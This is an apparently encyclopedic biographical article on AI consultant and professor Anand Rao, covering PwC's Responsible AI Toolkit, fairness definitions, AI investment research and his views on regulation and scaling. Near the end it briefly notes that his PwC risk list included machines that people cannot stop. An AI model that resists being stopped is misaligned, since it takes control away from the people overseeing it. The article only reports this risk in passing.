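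In his *Executive Briefing* talk that April, Rao used the same six kinds of risk to introduce responsible AI. He complained that academic studies did not give businesses step-by-step guidance, and proposed five areas of work that closely match the ones PwC launched in July. His work for governments and companies therefore overlapped, and his work for companies was partly an attempt to turn general principles into tests that a company could run.

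Rao did not trace any of this to his agent research. The reasons he gave were about how companies were using AI. One guess is that his decade of work on BDI agents also made him worry about large neural networks, because a programmer can read a BDI agent's plans to see what triggered an action but has no such list to read in a large neural network.

### The toolkit, applied to car insurance

PwC launched its Responsible AI Toolkit in early July 2019 at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. The toolkit is a consulting package of frameworks, questionnaires, advice and software, including a way to check a model's results against several definitions of bias. PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* divides the work into five areas.

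A hypothetical car insurer might set its premiums with a machine-learning model, using claims records, postcodes and a sensor in each car. This example is close to Rao's own work. Rao (2020), writing for the insurance magazine Carrier Management, described insurers that tracked customers' habits through sensors in the home and refunded part of the premium to careful drivers.

Governance comes first because the other four areas depend on it. The insurer has to decide who answers for the model, who can change it and how to detect faults. In Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI Podcast with Anand Rao*, recorded in 2021, Rao recommended three lines of defence. At the insurer, the data scientists would look for risks as they built the model, a separate compliance team would test it on data held back from training, and internal auditors would examine the whole process.

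Under ethics and regulation, the insurer would have to consider carefully how it used postcodes, an example Rao often applied to mortgages. In the United States, a zip code can be so closely correlated with ethnicity that a company using it disadvantages an ethnic group without recording anyone's ethnicity. This may be wrong even if it is legal. PwC would analyse the variable and leave the decision to the client. "We don't say what is right and what is wrong," Rao told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*.

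Interpretability and explainability matter when a driver asks why her premium has gone up. She needs to know which factors raised it and how she could lower it. A regulator or a data scientist would need a different explanation. The insurer may have to choose between a very accurate model that it can't explain and a slightly less accurate one that it can.

Robustness and security cover faults and attacks. PwC's example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit. The insurer's problems would be more ordinary, such as a faulty sensor that wrongly records harsh braking or a driver who tampers with the sensor. The insurer would also have to keep checking the model, because driving habits change and predictions based on old data become less accurate.

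Bias and fairness are the hardest area, because people disagree about what is fair. Rao told PwC Luxembourg that his colleagues had collected 32 mathematical definitions of fairness and that no algorithm could satisfy them all. Suppose the insurer adds a surcharge for drivers the model predicts will make a claim. Of the 1,000 drivers in group A, 200 will claim, and of the 1,000 in group B, 100 will. In both groups, the model correctly flags 80% of the drivers who will claim and wrongly flags 10% of those who won't.

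| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the surcharge and claim | 160 | 80 |
| Pay the surcharge but don't claim | 80 | 90 |
| Total who pay | 240 | 170 |
| Share of payers who don't claim | 33% | 53% |

The model is fair in that its error rates are the same for both groups. It is unfair to group A if fairness means that equal shares of each group should pay, since 24% of group A pays the surcharge and only 17% of group B does. If a surcharge should instead be equally likely to be correct in both groups, the model is unfair to group B, because more than half of the payers in that group never claim. The insurer can't fix this second problem while keeping the error rates equal unless the model stops surcharging anyone by mistake or the two groups start to claim equally often.

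Rao also doubted that equal treatment was always the right aim. Women live longer than men on average, and life insurers would say that charging the sexes differently only reflects the risk. In *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?* (strategy+business, 2019), he and his colleague Ilana Golbin advised business leaders and data scientists to choose a definition of fairness together before building the system. He thought a company that compared the definitions and recorded its reasons would show a regulator "sufficient due process". Such a record would prove that the insurer had considered group B, but group B might still have good reason to object.

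### Who built it, and whether it works

Rao presented the toolkit in public, but Golbin, now Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, probably led much of its development. IAPP's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, a biography from an association of privacy professionals, says that she has led PwC's global work on new methods for responsible AI since 2018, the year before the launch. She was then a manager, well below Rao in rank, and belonged to the team that contributed to his paper on national strategies. By 2025 she was a principal and PwC's Responsible AI Research Lead, according to Advertising Week's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*. Another colleague, Maria Axente, played a "crucial part" in the toolkit's development, according to AIMed's *Maria Axente*. Speakers and their employers usually supply such biographies, so they are weak evidence of exactly who did what.

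PwC's advice is open to the obvious objection that the firm sells what it recommends. Its guide ends by offering PwC's help, and PwC's *Responsible AI* advertises a service based on the toolkit. PwC also sponsored the conference session at which Rao presented the toolkit (Rao, 2019, *A practical guide to responsible AI*). At the launch, PwC said that the world would gain the $15.7 trillion only if organisations adopted responsible AI practices, but it had not tested this in any of the scenarios in its 2018 report.

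PwC's evidence of need has a similar weakness. Around 250 executives completed its questionnaire in May and June 2019. Only 25% said they would prioritise the ethical implications of an AI system before deploying it, and 56% would find it hard to explain what had caused a mistake. The questionnaire was PwC's own diagnostic, and PwC stood to win work if respondents did badly, though the failings may well be real.

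Rao also advised organisations that influence the rules for AI. The OECD lists him as a member of its network of AI experts and its group on computing power, and of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. He was on the advisory boards of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Northwestern University's MBAi programme, and had roles with the Responsible AI Institute, the Nordic AI Institute and the International Congress for the Governance of AI. PwC was meanwhile helping the Forum develop guidelines for company leaders, and PwC's toolkit was compatible with the Forum's. Rao was therefore advising these organisations while his firm sold responsible AI services, though this does not show that his advice was biased.

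His defence was that caution was part of PwC's trade. "As an audit firm we are naturally cautious and conservative," he told The Innovator, adding that PwC was not telling companies to avoid AI. He argued that careless use exposed companies to financial, operational and reputational damage, and he advised them to start small, update their existing risk controls and avoid new programmes costing millions of dollars. That advice is the best answer to the objection, because a firm interested only in fees would have less reason to give it.

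There is much less evidence that the toolkit works. In 2021 Rao told Fiddler AI that most organisations in a global survey by his team were still experimenting with responsible AI, and he blamed too few tools, too little regulation and too many frameworks. PwC ran another survey in 2025, and in its *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025), Jennifer Kosar, who leads its AI assurance work in the United States, discusses how organisations are putting the principles into practice. Surveys like these can show that companies have adopted new procedures. Testing whether the procedures make prices or loans fairer would require comparing decisions at companies that use them with decisions at similar companies that don't, and no known study has done this for PwC's toolkit.

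## Teaching, research and public views at Carnegie Mellon

At Carnegie Mellon, Rao holds a distinguished service professorship in applied data science and AI, based at Heinz College. The university also calls him "Program Head" without naming the programme. It is probably the master's degree in AI systems management, since *Heinz College Announces New Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence Systems Management* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024) names him as its faculty co-chair. The university announced the degree on 21 October 2024, with classes to begin in fall 2025. It prepares students for jobs such as AI engineer, AI strategy consultant and AI governance specialist, so it teaches much of what Rao's teams did for PwC's clients.

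### Teaching

Rao teaches courses on responsible AI and on operationalizing AI, which means getting a model into daily use and keeping it working. Heinz College's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum*, a set of four courses that anyone can reuse, includes one on each subject. In the operationalizing course, students follow a system through its whole life cycle, learn to estimate its costs and returns, and use software for running and monitoring models. In the responsible AI course, they practise audits and impact assessments and study the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency.

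Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing AI Systems* also lists him as one of three faculty members for an online certificate advertised for 2026–27. The certificate is meant for managers with at least five years' experience and requires no technical background. The three courses cost $5,656 each. In the first, students learn which problems suit AI and whether to build a system or buy one. In the second, they write a governance plan and learn what to tell people after something has gone wrong. The third is about organising the work, including whom to hire and which projects to do first.

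The evidence for two other courses is weaker. Only *Anand Rao, PhD, MBA*, a me.sh profile that looks machine-written, lists a course on applications of large language models and another on agent-based models and digital twins, which are simulations that users keep updated to match a real object or system. Both subjects do fit the expertise listed on his university page.

In an interview with Higher Education Digest, apparently from 2024, Rao described how he teaches ethics. He combines several harms caused by AI into a single case, so students have to deal with them together. He holds debates on questions with no easy answer. He also designs games, such as "AI Governance Game" and "AI Bias Game", and has students make their own.

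Heinz students also do projects for outside clients. Heinz College's *Building AI for the Final Frontier* (2026) describes five master's students in public policy who wrote recommendations for NASA on governing AI in human spaceflight. They also built a prototype language model that uses NASA's policies to answer astronauts' questions. The subject is close to Rao's, and he worked on NASA projects early in his career, but it is unclear whether he advised this one.

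While Rao was at Carnegie Mellon, Rethink Retail, a retail-industry media company, put him on its list of top AI leaders of 2024, in the research and academia category. Carnegie Mellon also lists a Distinguished Alumnus Award from BITS Pilani and an "Enterprise CXO Leader of the Year" award from CogX, which runs a technology festival, but gives no year for either, so they may predate his time there.

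### AI investment and exports

The only article on Rao's university profile is the 2023 paper in *Scientific Reports*, which continues his earlier work on national AI strategies. A first version appeared in March 2021, while Rao was still at PwC, so most of the research probably predates his professorship. The lead author was Saurabh Mishra of the company Taiyō.AI. Rao's other co-authors were Robert Koopman, Giuditta De Prato, Israel Osorio-Rodarte, Julie Kim, Nikola Spatafora, Keith Strier and Andrea Zaccaria, from organisations that included the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the chip maker Nvidia.

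They wanted to know whether a country that specialises in one kind of AI later becomes strong in particular exports. A government could then choose AI projects that suit its economy. Their example is Bangladesh, which depends heavily on making clothes and might look for the kinds of AI most closely related to that industry.

Mishra and colleagues combined figures on private investment in 29 kinds of AI, covering 80 countries, with export figures for 35 types of goods and 12 types of services. To decide what counts as a specialisation, they used a standard measure from trade economics called revealed comparative advantage:

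RCA = (sector's share of the country's total) ÷ (sector's share of the world total)

If farming technology attracts 10% of a country's AI investment and 4% of the world's, the country's RCA in that sector is 2.5. Anything above 1 counts as a specialisation. The measure prevents large economies from dominating the results in every sector, but one or two deals can make a country with very little AI investment appear specialised.

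The next step links each kind of AI to each export. The strength of a link from AI sector a to export g is

B(a→g) = (1/u) × Σ M(c,a) × M(c,g) / d(c)

The sum runs over all countries c. M is 1 if the country has the specialisation and 0 if it doesn't. AI investment is measured in one year and exports in the same year or a later one. Here u is the number of countries specialising in a, and d(c) is the number of exports in which country c specialises.

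Suppose four countries specialise in farming AI and two of them later specialise in processed food. One of the two has 5 export specialisations and the other has 20. The strength of the link between farming AI and processed food is ¼ × (1/5 + 1/20), or 0.0625. The country with 20 specialisations contributes a quarter as much as the other, because a country that exports almost everything provides little evidence about which industries are related.

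Some links would appear by chance, so the researchers compared each one with links in randomised networks and kept the many that passed a 5% significance test. Countries that invested in farming AI tended to specialise later in agrochemicals, processed food and fruit, while those that invested in robotic automation tended to specialise later in machinery and metal products. Investment in one kind of AI also tended to precede investment in others. Image recognition and personal finance had the most connections, and the researchers suggest that small developing countries could start with sectors like these.

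The advice goes further than the evidence supports. With 29 kinds of AI and 47 exports, there are 1,363 possible links, of which about 68 would pass a 5% test by chance for each pair of years. The researchers deliberately kept any link that passed for at least one pair, arguing that a stricter test would discard real connections. As a result, no single link is very reliable. Links such as the one from drone and satellite AI to coal exports need other evidence before a government acts on them.

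Even if a link is real, the AI investment may not have caused the exports. The formula counts a country that was already a strong exporter of machinery before anyone there invested in robotics, and an established machinery industry is an obvious reason to invest in robotics. Mishra and colleagues left links from exports to AI for future research. Their data are also thinnest where advice would be most useful. Sub-Saharan Africa received 0.2% of the world's AI investment in 2019–2020, yet the paper uses Nigeria's AI specialisations to recommend directions for the country.

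### Regulation and returns

Rao believes that governments will eventually have to regulate AI. In comments to InformationWeek, which Carnegie Mellon University quotes without a date, he compared AI without government oversight to a speeding car with no brakes or steering wheel. He told Higher Education Digest that rules and social policies were needed so that AI would support human decisions and not replace them. The car comparison is a good argument for safeguards, but companies might say that they can provide their own. Rao's better argument for government regulation may be one he made at PwC, where he classed unemployment and monopoly as risks that no single company could deal with.

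Rao's comments on business have become more guarded, though they are compatible with his earlier position. At PwC he co-wrote the report that put AI's possible contribution to the world economy at $15.7 trillion. Later, at Carnegie Mellon, he told Higher Education Digest that people often wrongly assume advances in generative AI will automatically bring companies better returns and countries faster growth.

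According to Carnegie Mellon University, he told InformationWeek in January 2025 that companies' three main difficulties with returns on AI are measuring, realising and maintaining them. For example, a company may not know how much time an AI assistant saves. Even if it does, it gains nothing unless staff use that time for something valuable. The gain can also shrink later as the data change or the system becomes more expensive to run. In another undated comment, Rao told the magazine CIO that generative AI tools were changing so quickly that companies could not settle on a way of using them. He said they needed advice that would hold for three months rather than a new plan every two weeks.

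### How a decision log could work

Rao suggests keeping a decision log as one way to measure returns. Sharma lists it among the main points of their interview as a way to compare AI with human decision-making. The published interview includes no design for the log. A basic one would need to record the facts of each case, the AI's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome.

In an invented example, a factory has to decide whether to replace a part in each of 200 pumps. An engineer writes down her decisions before she sees the AI's recommendations, so that the AI can't influence her. She and the AI agree on 160 pumps, so those cases can't show which of them is better. Inspections and breakdowns later show which was right about each of the other 40.

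| Invented figures | Disagreements | AI right | Engineer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer pumps | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Older pumps | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| All pumps | 40 | 26 | 14 |

If each wrong decision costs $500, following the engineer every time in these cases would cost $13,000 for 26 mistakes, and following the AI would cost $7,000 for 14. The AI would therefore save the factory $6,000 before its own cost. The factory would gain $2,000 if the AI cost $4,000 to run over the period, but would lose $2,000 if it cost $8,000, even though the AI is right more often than the engineer.

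The factory could do even better by following the AI on newer pumps and the engineer on older ones, which would leave eight mistakes, costing $4,000. This fits another point Rao made in the interview, that organisations have to manage trust in both directions, because people need to know when to trust the AI and the AI needs guidance on which human decisions to trust. But the rule would be based on only 40 cases, so the factory should check it on further cases before relying on it. By keeping the log going, the factory would also notice if the AI got worse.

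A log is less useful when the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so if the AI would have approved the loan, the log can't show which decision was right. The bank could approve a few of these applicants at random to find out, but it would have to accept some losses.

### The limits of scale

In the same interview, last updated in May 2025, Rao rejected the belief that more data and computing power would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He told Sharma that this belief overlooks how complex human intelligence is, and that researchers should also draw on older theories. He was hopeful that combining generative AI with traditional AI would improve reasoning and planning, the subjects of his own work on BDI agents.

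AI has since achieved things that many people would have taken as signs of human-level intelligence, including proofs of major open problems in mathematics. These successes do not settle Rao's claim, which is about what produces intelligence rather than how much of it AI has. They would refute him only if more data and computing power had been enough to produce them, but AI companies have also changed how they train models to reason and have given them tools. Rao never denied that new methods could work. Failures at everyday professional work would not prove him right either, since larger models of the same kind might succeed. A fair test would be to increase only the data and computing power and check whether such failures disappeared.

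### Agents, alignment and an investor's interest

Rao said less in these interviews about the new generation of AI agents. He told Sharma that smaller language models could let agents reason on phones and other local devices. He also warned Higher Education Digest that people overestimate AI when they expect it to work without much human oversight. That judgement was about the systems of the time and would need revisiting as they improve. His other reason for oversight, that people have to keep AI in line with ethical standards and business goals, would still apply to a much more capable system.

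He called value alignment, the problem of getting AI to understand and act on human values, a central theme of his research. The subject came up when he discussed his favourite non-academic book, Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Service Model*, a novel about a robot servant that begins to question its purpose. He did not say in either interview whether he thought a failure of alignment could cause a catastrophe, although his list of risks at PwC had included machines that people cannot stop.

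Rao also has a financial interest in the field as a venture partner at Golden Sparrow, which invests in young AI companies. He told Sharma that he looked for companies combining traditional and generative AI. Such companies would benefit if he is right that scale is not enough. He may well have chosen them because he already held that view, but the interest is still relevant to his comments on where AI is going.

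The same is true, to a lesser extent, of his comments on competition. In April 2025, during the US government's antitrust case against Google, rivals such as OpenAI and Perplexity argued that Google's dominance of search held back their AI products. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Rao told Yahoo Finance that these companies probably wanted the distribution offered by Google's Chrome browser more than they needed all of Google's data. Neither company was the kind of early-stage start-up he described to Sharma, but a decision that opened up Google's distribution could have helped smaller AI companies too.
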